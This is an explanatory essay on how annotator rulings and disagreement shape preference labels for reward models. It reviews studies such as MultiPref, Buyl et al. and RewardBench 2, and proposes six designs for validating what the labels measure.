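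| Errors | A false statement that some annotators may have missed | 14% | 24% |
| Wording of a refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste and perspective, not from mistakes. This is good evidence against treating every minority vote as a random slip, as the noise models in earlier work do. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. When two annotators split over length, the analysis can't show whether they like different lengths, whether they read the word "helpful" differently, or whether one saw an answer from the guideline author that the other missed.

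### How reward models score contested pairs

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. When annotators agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority verdicts gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning. Training on every annotator's label lowered this to 67%. Both models gave their favoured response about the same chance when annotators disagreed.

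Another type of model predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. When it was trained on combined labels, its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify a contested pair. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A small gap therefore did not help identify contested pairs.

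In theory, training on every label should help, because an even split pushes the Bradley-Terry gap between two answers' scores towards zero. But the model has to score new pairs from their text alone. If most annotators like detailed answers, it will probably score the more detailed answer higher, whether or not the pair would divide people. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model couldn't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from one that divides people evenly, because the correct gap is zero for both.

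Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a spread of scores for each response as well as an average. On MultiPref, this raised the score for detecting contested pairs to 0.615 without making the model worse at picking the preferred response. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. Both models improved detection, but a developer who relied on them would still miss many contested pairs.

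Later researchers have treated the same disagreements in different ways. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model can predict several peaks in the ratings, and does so more often where annotators disagree more. Two clusters could reflect two tastes, but they would also appear if only half the annotators knew about a ruling.

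*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes into proportions, so a 3–1 split becomes a label of 0.75. These labels preserve the size of each majority, but the paper discards pairs with an even split, so the reward model isn't trained on the most contested pairs.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each MultiPref annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. This method assumes that much of the disagreement among annotators is error, which Zhang and colleagues dispute. The resulting assistants did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by an AI model, and the gains remained with a second AI judge.

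That isn't strong evidence that the outvoted annotators were wrong, because AI judges are decisive about contested pairs too. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company that had deliberately chosen to send people with headaches to a pharmacist would probably get a lower score from this judge for following its own policy.

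### Discretion when principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, ask how much freedom a set of principles leaves the annotator. For each pair of responses, they work out which one each principle favours. There is consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. The annotator has discretion when there is conflict or indifference.

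On the headache question, "be helpful" favours the response that gives the dose, while "refer to experts" favours the one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs on which these principles conflict in this way, and annotators side with "be helpful" on 40. Buyl and colleagues would give "be helpful" a supremacy of 40% over "refer to experts". They turn these percentages into a priority score for each principle, using the same sigmoid as the Bradley-Terry model. With only these two principles, "refer to experts" would score 0.41 higher than "be helpful", the same lead the pharmacist response had before the ruling.

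Their other two measures are arbitrariness and discrepancy. Arbitrariness is how often a judge goes against a consensus of the principles. For example, if the principles all favoured "911" over "I don't know" as the answer to a question about the emergency number, an annotator who chose "I don't know" would count as arbitrary. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite orders, so it is 0% for identical rankings and would average 50% for random ones.

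Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness half of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, introduced by Bai and colleagues, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so Buyl and colleagues used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which response each principle favoured.

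The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. The table gives results for some of the judges, with discrepancy measured against the human annotators' general preferences.

| Judge | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – | 14.4% | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
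| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% | 6.9% | 22.2% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the annotators did, but the language models trained with them did not. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not pass human discretion on to the final model. But they measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two responses, while RLHF trains a model to write responses. The training could have changed what a small model writes without making it better at choosing between responses.

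"Arbitrariness" is also a harsh word for what Buyl and colleagues measured in people. Anthropic's annotators finished their work before these 21 principles existed, and GPT-4o doesn't necessarily apply the principles correctly. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness was below 1%, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to its being compared with itself. The annotators' 28.9% means that they chose the response favoured by the consensus of principles, as judged by GPT-4o, about 71% of the time, which is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on a different dataset. Some of the 28.9% is surely carelessness, but a ruling that overrode one of the borrowed principles would also count as arbitrary.

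Rulings could also make annotators appear to have used more discretion than they did. Suppose one ruling tells annotators to give medicine doses, and another tells them to refer legal questions to a lawyer. If the dataset has 50 conflicts of each kind and everyone obeys, "be helpful" wins half of its conflicts with "refer to experts". Annotators would seem to have weighed the two principles case by case, even though the rulings left them no choice. Buyl and colleagues found that no principle always won or always lost among the human annotators, and concluded that annotators made full use of their latitude. That may be right, but a mix of such rulings would give the same result.

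They compare annotators with judges in court, who also have to weigh principles against one another. Courts build precedents slowly, and other courts can review them. A ruling in an annotation project is a sort of precedent too, but usually only the team that has to follow it knows about it.

### The same items as ratings and as comparisons

An annotator's choice can also depend on the form of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness portion and half from the harmlessness portion. The students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. They also compared the same responses in pairs, at a different time and in a different order, and could choose no preference. Two students labelled each item.

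The researchers deliberately kept the instructions general and didn't define "quality", so few studies of preference data come closer to labelling without rulings, although the students had the same one-hour training session with worked examples.

In this study, comparisons had no clear advantage over ratings, although developers often assume they are more reliable. Two students made the same choice on 59% of items when they compared responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers worked out the choice from their ratings. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

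The students were not very consistent with themselves either. A student's comparison matched the choice her own ratings implied only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed with each other. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format. In about 12% of cases, the student favoured one response when comparing and the other when rating.

Slovic's gamblers similarly chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. But each student used each format only once per item, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. A third round that repeated one of the formats would have measured that inconsistency.

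They also conclude that hardly any items are ambiguous in every format, because only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each item had only two students, who could easily guess the same way on a hard item and make it seem easy. The overlap is also higher than the roughly 10–15% expected if the two sets were unrelated, so some items do seem to be harder in both formats.

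The questions an annotator brings to a guideline author may depend on the form she is filling in. The headache pair is hard to compare because a dose and a referral are good in different ways. An annotator who rated the responses separately might give both a 4 and never ask about them, so the guideline author would not make a ruling.

### Consistency as a test of genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues use inconsistency to decide whether a label reflects a preference. They sort responses into four types: non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference but answers anyway; constructed preferences, formed on the spot; measurement artifacts, caused by problems such as misreading the task; and genuine preferences, which should be stable over time and under rewording.

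They tried this on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and classified each case by reading it.

| Type | Example of a reply | Scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly answer to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
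| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement | 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a reason for the scores, but someone who had just seen a better greeting might have had one. The researchers also picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't indicate how common each type is among labels in general.

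Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026). Its annotators, in the United States, rated how harmful prompts were rather than how good responses were. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of her ratings. A ratio near 0 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the annotator's preferences are weak or absent.

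Suppose five prompts about weapons range from building a bomb to the history of gunpowder. One annotator has learned a ruling that anything about weapons is harmful, so she rates all five at 90. Her ratings don't vary, so her ratio is zero. A second annotator reads each prompt carefully and gives 95, 80, 60, 20 and 10. If random sets of the second annotator's ratings vary about as much, her ratio is 1. By this measure the first annotator's preferences are more genuine, even though she is repeating a rule and the second is distinguishing between prompts.

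One of the paper's main results is that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators are too permissive, but the difference could also arise because some annotators treat whole themes as dangerous, which would make them both stricter and more uniform. They could have made such blanket rules for themselves without learning them from anyone.

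The researchers got the 18.6% by dropping the half of the annotators above the median ratio, then repeatedly sampling five people and taking a majority vote. According to the appendix, the result changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the headline figure. If 18.6% is the sum of the two counts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would have changed if they had removed a random half instead, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

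Repeating the same question is a better test than comparing different prompts, but it has the same problem with rulings. In the headache example, 40% of annotators chose the dose before the ruling and 95% did afterwards. Suppose each annotator decides afresh every time, with those probabilities. Before the ruling, an annotator who saw the pair twice would give the same answer 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Afterwards, the figure would be about 90% (0.95² + 0.05²). A developer who kept only consistent labels would mostly keep those made after the ruling, and might believe these were the more genuine preferences.

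Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency isn't sufficient for validity, because an annotator may consistently apply an unusual interpretation, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". A ruling can give a whole team the same interpretation. The paper's tests are still useful for finding labels that don't reflect any preference, but they can't show whose preference a stable label records.

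### Annotators left out of training

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models for InstructGPT had learned only the quirks of the people who labelled their training data. A model that had should do badly at predicting anyone else's choices. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators outside the training groups, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups.

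OpenAI also hired a separate set of annotators who produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the original annotators did.

The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that the reward models hadn't just memorised individual tastes. But all five groups belonged to one team that had passed the same screening, worked from the same instructions, and could read the researchers' answers in the same chat room. Even with a fifth of the annotators left out, the training labels could still reflect rulings that the whole team had heard.

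An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose rulings cover 20% of pairs, and the reward model always follows the ruling, which matches 95% of the team's choices on those pairs. If the model predicts 63% of choices on the remaining pairs, its accuracy on a left-out group is 69%. For people who have never heard of the rulings and would agree with them on only 40% of the covered pairs, accuracy falls to 58%. Testing on the left-out group would not reveal this drop.

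The separately hired annotators are a somewhat better test, since the researchers hadn't selected them for agreement. But they came through the same vendors, and the paper doesn't specify which answers from the chat room they had seen, if any. Annotators could also easily agree that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 without any guidance, because GPT-3 often didn't follow instructions at all. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

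### Language models that label from guidelines

Language models can label data using the same guidelines as human annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) studies what happens when those guidelines are incomplete. The task was to mark the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. Unlike most preference data, these abstracts come with gold labels.

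A model first labels ten documents using the existing human guidelines. The system compares these labels with the gold labels and finds the most common kind of mistake. The model then explains the mistake, writes a general rule with exceptions, and adds it to the guidelines. It labels the documents again, and the cycle repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

In one case, the model kept skipping conditions that appeared in lists, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash". The revised guidelines required it to mark each item. When Kim and colleagues tested the revised guidelines on 100 other documents, the labels were better but still left considerable room for improvement.

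The new rule has the same effect as a ruling, although nobody asked a question or argued for an answer. Human annotators had already done most of the interpretation when they decided how to label such lists. The model had to infer their decision from examples, and ten documents may fit several different rules.

A model that infers rules from preference labels could easily overgeneralise. If the gold labels favour the response that gives a painkiller dose from the leaflet, the model might infer the right rule about leaflets, but it might also infer that annotators should prefer direct answers to all medical questions. Kim and colleagues guard against this by requiring exceptions and by checking each revision against cases the model already gets right. Those checks only help if the examples include a medical question where the direct answer is worse.

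A model also has to interpret a word like "harmful" when it labels a new response, and by default it does so without asking anyone. Using several models may not add different interpretations. In Buyl and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally gave the principles similar priorities, although different companies had built them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that small language models agreed with each other much more than with people. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so newer ones may match people better.

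A developer can measure the effect of a particular rule by running the same model on the same pairs with and without the rule and counting the labels that change. This comparison doesn't work with the same human annotators, because they can't forget a ruling they have already learned.

### Rulings among the pairs that everyone agrees on

Most of these analyses look for disagreement between annotators or inconsistency within one annotator. A ruling that everyone follows removes both, so the pairs it affects would be among the 61% of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues didn't class as diverging, along with pairs where one response was simply better.

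MultiPref identifies its annotators by number, so a researcher can see that one person often votes against the others, but not whether that person has unusual tastes or missed a message about the instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe how the two datasets' creators recruited and instructed annotators, but not what happened when someone was unsure. Without the annotators' questions and the answers they received, nobody can tell which unanimous pairs reflect shared preferences and which reflect shared instructions.

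The public datasets may also understate how common rulings are elsewhere. Rulings probably spread more easily in a small team, and about 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2 and 189 labelled MultiPref, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT.

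## How to read and validate a reward model trained on negotiated labels

When a reward model scores one response 2.94 higher than another, the Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a 95% chance that someone would choose the higher-scoring response, but it doesn't specify who. Given how annotators work, it is safest to read the score as predicting what a particular team would choose under a particular version of its guidance. That guidance includes the written guidelines, any rulings, and whatever team members picked up in training or from each other.

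In the headache example, the score therefore predicts how this team applies the ruling, not what users want. The difference matters little when one response has an arithmetic error, because the team and the public would mostly choose the same response.

Even this reading is simplified, because a reward model trained on labels from before and after a ruling predicts a blend of the two sets of labels.

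### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they set aside before training. If they pick these at random, the test labels come from the same annotators, months and rulings as the training labels. An accuracy of 78% then means that the model would correctly predict about 78% of the labels this team would produce next, as long as the guidance and the mix of prompts stayed the same. That number is useful to a developer who wants the team to apply company policy, but it is weak evidence about what anyone outside the team prefers.

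A reward model can sometimes predict annotators' choices more often than the annotators agree with each other, so their agreement rate is not necessarily a ceiling on accuracy, though people often treat it as one. InstructGPT's reward models predicted its annotators' choices about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (roughly 73% of the time), but the models may still have had room to improve. If 84% of annotators favour the same response on every pair, two of them agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always picks the favourite is right 84% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree about 73% of the time, but no model can beat 73%. An agreement rate of 73% therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 73% and 84%, and a developer needs several labels per pair to find out where.

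Rulings raise the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach on the team's labels. Before the headache ruling, 60% of the team favoured the pharmacist, so the best possible accuracy on that pair was 60%. The ruling raised both figures to 95%. If similar rulings covered a tenth of all pairs, the maximum accuracy across all pairs would rise by 3.5 percentage points without the model getting any better at predicting what users prefer.

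For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when annotators judge by preference.

### Where benchmarks get their answers

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same items, but their correct answers come from many different places. The original *RewardBench* (2024) gives the reward model two responses and counts a win if it scores the "verified" better one higher. Its successor has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them typed by real chatbot users. In most of its domains, the reward model must find the one correct response among four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, deliberately avoided human preference labels because they found them too subjective.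 They established the correct answers in six ways:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o judged accuracy, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude disagreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", followed by a manual check |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote among models' answers, followed by a manual check |
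| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, followed by a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answered a slightly altered prompt; the researchers checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

A high score therefore mostly shows that a reward model can recognise errors and irrelevant answers. The safety items also depend on a policy. For example, the benchmark treats a refusal as the correct response to a request for instructions on building a homemade tattoo gun. If a company's guidelines favoured explaining how to do it hygienically, its reward model would lose points for following them. Malik and colleagues left out several disputed categories, including subjective matters and unclear requests. This makes the benchmark fairer, but the score is least informative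 about these cases, where annotators are especially likely to need rulings.

Other benchmarks use human choices. PPE Preference, which *Diffusion Reward Models* lists at 16,038 pairs, takes its answers from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare responses and vote. Personalized RewardBench, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's rubric. In *R-Align* (2026), one model scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and 65.2 on PPE Preference. Averaging the two scores would wrongly treat them as measurements of one ability.

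Some answer keys are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were less likely to choose the official answer. GPT-5.4, after weighing several strong models' opinions, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. According to one official answer, women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for building items, and others were copied from older datasets.

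The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the flagged answers on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It also ranks first in Malik and colleagues' table for RewardBench 2. Land, who also worked on Malik's paper, and Bikel can't tell whether its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers tuned it too closely to them. In either case, part of its score probably comes from reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

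A reward model may score above 50% on pairs without using the content of the responses. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a predictor that used only the responses' surface form reproduced 55–67% of the labels in public preference sets. Developers should run a similar baseline on their own test pairs.

### Six validation designs

None of these benchmarks uses the developer's own team, so finding out what that team's labels measure requires extra data. Researchers have tried versions of all six designs below, though mostly on other kinds of labels.

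| Design | What it can reveal | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Record a private label before discussion | How many labels consultation changed | Tried on facts and sarcasm; proposed for preference labels |
| Store the guideline version and ruling | Which rule lay behind a label | Tried in a small study of news sentences; proposed for preference labels |
| Split test data by ruling, team or date | Whether accuracy depends on guidance seen in training | Tried with groups of annotators; proposed for rulings |
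| Have a second team use only the written guidelines | How much of the standard is unwritten | Second teams tried; this version proposed |
| Change one clause, relabel and retrain | What the clause does to scores | Tried with screen layouts; proposed for clauses |
| Compare scores with users' choices | Whether the scores predict what users prefer | Tried |

### A private label before discussion

The annotator chooses a response, and the software locks her answer before she can open the chat or see anyone else's label. If she then consults someone, she chooses again, and the developer keeps both answers. On the headache pair, the record might show "pharmacist" followed by "dose". Comparing the two answers across all consulted pairs would show how many labels consultation changed, a number missing from developers' early papers.

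This adds little work, because she has to form a first opinion anyway. But her private label may still reflect earlier guidance, such as a ruling she remembers from last month. The developer should also ask her to choose again on some pairs she hasn't discussed, to show how often she changes her mind without discussion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets include repeated and reworded items and randomize the order of responses.

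### The guideline behind each label

The simplest log records two things with each label, the version of the guidelines in force and an ID for any ruling the annotator used. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which clarify the guidelines and leave earlier labels valid, from modifications, which can invalidate them. The painkiller ruling is hard to classify. It looks like an update because it contradicts nothing in the written guidelines, but before the ruling most of the team would have chosen the other response. Checking whether a ruling contradicts the guidelines is therefore not enough to decide which labels to redo.

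*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more thorough record called guideline-centred annotation. Annotators select the guidelines that apply to an item rather than assigning a label, and a table written by the researchers converts those guidelines into a label.

In their test, two annotators used this method on 200 news sentences, choosing from 12 guidelines about what makes a sentence subjective or objective. Two others labelled the same sentences in the usual way. The guideline method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the usual method. With only two people per method, some of that difference may come from the annotators rather than the method.

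The annotators using the new method chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of them their choices led to the same label. An ordinary dataset would record those 66 as agreement and omit the annotators' different reasons. The other two annotators said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulted the guidelines mostly for hard sentences.

For preference labels, annotators could mark which clauses each response satisfies, such as "gives the leaflet's dose with a warning" or "refers the user to an expert". Whoever writes the table, not the annotators, would then decide which clause takes priority. That suits a company applying its own policy, but not one that wants to know how annotators weigh the clauses against each other.

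The method also assumes that the guidelines stay fixed. Ruggeri and colleagues accept that guidelines often change, and argue that the record would then help researchers find the affected items. This would work well for a revised clause but less well for a new ruling, because earlier annotators couldn't have selected a rule that didn't exist yet.

### Test data split by ruling, team or date

A developer with a log of the rulings can remove every pair covered by a few of them, train on the rest, and test on the removed pairs. Suppose the model predicts 95% of the labels on painkiller pairs after an ordinary random split, but only 45% when all the pairs covered by the painkiller ruling are left out of training. The model evidently learned the ruling from labels that followed it and couldn't infer it from the others. It will probably do no better on the next hard case the guideline author decides.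 The main drawback of this test is that it requires retraining the model.

Splitting the labels by annotator, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, tests for personal quirks but not for shared guidance. Splitting by date is harder to interpret, because the prompts, the staff and the models writing the responses may change along with the rulings. Relabelling a fixed set of pairs every few months removes most of these problems. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating annotation at different times and in different settings, then correlating the combined ratings from each round.

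In any of these splits, a test set that covers many rulings is better than one with many pairs under a few rulings, because labels under the same ruling tend to be right or wrong together.

### A second team with only the written guidelines

The second team labels the same pairs without access to the first team's chat, training or rulings. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need to train annotators exposes gaps in the written guidelines. The second team's labels would show how much those gaps matter.

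Two teams can also disagree because their members are inconsistent. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a correction for this using four million judgments of facial expressions, collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They calculate a cross-kappa from pairs of labels in which each label comes from a different team, and then normalise it:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within team 1 × kappa within team 2).

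Suppose kappa is 0.60 within the first team, 0.40 within the second and 0.30 between them. If both teams applied the same standard, the cross-kappa should be about √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.49. The normalised value is 0.30 / 0.49 = 0.61, well below 1, so the teams probably apply different standards. Rulings that only the first team knows would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the teams' backgrounds.

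*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) illustrates the second possibility. Trained internal annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The internal group matched AI judges on 64% of pairs and the external group on 44%. The internal annotators were also highly educated, so training may not explain the whole gap. A useful second team should resemble the first in everything except what it has heard about the task. At five minutes a pair, relabelling 1,000 pairs would take about 83 hours.

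A language model would be cheaper than a team, but one model with one prompt is a poor substitute. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version and 0.76 between different versions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and version.

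### One changed clause

For this test, a developer randomly assigns annotators to two versions of the guidelines that differ in one clause. Both groups label the same pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on each set of labels. For the painkiller ruling, the developer could check whether the two models' scores also differ on questions about a herbal supplement with no leaflet. If they do, the reward model trained with the ruling has applied it more widely than the author wrote it.

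Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran a similar experiment with 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language the same but presented the questions in five ways. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language.

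The researchers then trained small language models on the labels from each version. The models' predictions differed, but each model was no better at predicting labels from its own version than from the others. A change in procedure can therefore alter the labels without giving a model an advantage on its own team's test data. A ruling may well have a stronger effect, because it flips the labels on a recognisable kind of case instead of slightly shifting the overall rate.

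This is the most expensive design because it requires two full sets of labels. It also needs a control in which two groups get identical guidelines, to show how much the resulting reward models differ anyway.

### Users who never saw the guidelines

A developer can test whether scores predict what users prefer by asking users to choose between responses without giving them the guidelines. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on votes from an arena where people compare chatbots. The proprietary model predicted the winner in 74.2% of 376 general pairs, and the public one in 59.6%. On maths pairs, the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%. These results exclude ties, so they don't cover the pairs that voters found hardest to separate.

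In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) used a survey to choose between two filters for a workplace assistant at a technology company. They recruited 80 people resembling the assistant's users and showed them questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. Participants thought most of these questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, so the researchers chose the stricter filter.

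But the participants had learned the researchers' definitions of those categories, and nobody asked them whether the assistant should refuse to answer. Someone could agree that a question about a good leaving present calls for an opinion and still want the assistant to give one. A better survey would ask users whether the assistant should refuse such questions.

Surveys like this can be cheap, since paying eighty participants $4 each costs $320 before fees. Their answers are good evidence of what users prefer, but not of whether a medicine dose is correct, since many users wouldn't notice a wrong one.

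### An example with three accuracies

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs it wasn't trained on. The model predicts 78% of the original team's labels, 70% of those from a second team that had only the written guidelines, and 61% of users' choices. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, or more if a few rulings cover many of the pairs. All three groups judged the same pairs, so the differences can't come from one group having easier ones.

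The obvious explanation for the first gap is that the original team followed unwritten rulings. If these rulings cover 20% of pairs, and on those pairs the model predicts 95% of the original team's labels but only 55% of the second team's, those pairs alone account for the 8-point drop.

But carelessness could also lower accuracy to 70%. If the second team gave the same labels as the original team but accidentally reversed 14% of them, accuracy would be 0.86 × 78% + 0.14 × 22%, or about 70%.

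The gap between the second team and users may also arise because the guidelines deliberately favour responses that users don't, because users miss errors that annotators catch, or because users disagree with each other. If users split 65 to 35 on every pair, no model could predict more than 65% of their choices, and 61% would be close to the best possible result.

| Gap | Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
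|---|---|---|
| 78% to 70% | Unwritten rulings | The gap is mostly on pairs covered by rulings, and shrinks when the second team learns them |
| 78% to 70% | A careless second team | The gap appears everywhere, and the second team's members often contradict themselves |
| 78% to 70% | A different reading of "helpful" | The second team is consistent but gives different reasons |
| 70% to 61% | A policy that users don't share | The gap is mostly on pairs where a particular clause applies |
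| 70% to 61% | Disagreement among users | Several users who judge the same pair often split |
| 70% to 61% | Errors that users miss | Users change their choice when someone points out the error |

The right response depends on the explanation. If unwritten rulings cause the first gap, the developer should write them down. If users dislike a safety policy, the company may reasonably keep it, but shouldn't advertise the scores as a measure of what users prefer. Retraining on users' choices would be a mistake if users failed to notice wrong doses.

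The 61% also needs a baseline. If a predictor that always chose the longer response got 60% on the same pairs, the reward model would be only slightly better at predicting users' choices.

### Consultation may improve the labels

Someone could object that a test shouldn't treat consultation as contamination, because annotators consult to make their labels better. There is good evidence that consulting does improve labels. In the experiments on biographical questions, crowdworkers who exchanged reasons became more accurate.

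Recording annotators' private labels before they consult lets the developer test whether consultation helps or harms. The developer can check whether, after consultation, annotators' answers are closer to users' choices or, on factual questions, to experts' answers. If they move closer only to the guideline author's answers, consultation has made the labels a better measure of company policy, which may be all the developer wanted.

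### Performance in use

Another objection is that reward models exist to train assistants, so only the assistant's performance matters. Accuracy is an incomplete guide to that performance. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants. Some of the highest scorers produced worse assistants because they came from a different model family than the assistant. In *R-Align*, two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but training with one made the assistant much worse.

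Developers still have to judge performance by some standard. Malik and colleagues mostly used tasks like maths, coding and following instructions, which don't show whether an assistant should give a painkiller dose. A developer could measure user satisfaction, compliance with company policy, or medical accuracy, and the same assistant might do well on one and badly on another. Choosing among these measures raises the same question as choosing what the labels should measure. Tests in use also come late, and a bad result doesn't show which ruling caused it.

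### Cost and confidentiality

If keeping a full record of guidelines always made labelling take two and a half times as long, a developer could keep one for only a random tenth of the labels, which would add about 15% to the total labelling time. Storing a version number and a ruling number for the rest would take very little effort. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also expects repeated judgments and information about annotators to add only a "modest additional cost", though the amount would depend on the project.

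Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to publishing the log than to keeping one, because rulings can reveal a client's plans or help people get around safety rules. A developer could release the labels with dates and anonymous ruling numbers but leave out the text of the rulings. Outsiders could then split the data by ruling and see how much accuracy depended on each one, although they couldn't judge whether the rulings were sensible.

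Even a private log of the guidance behind each decision would help people notice when guidance has been lost. Facebook lost its exception for posts about prisoners' conditions, and with such a log, someone could have noticed that moderators had stopped citing it.
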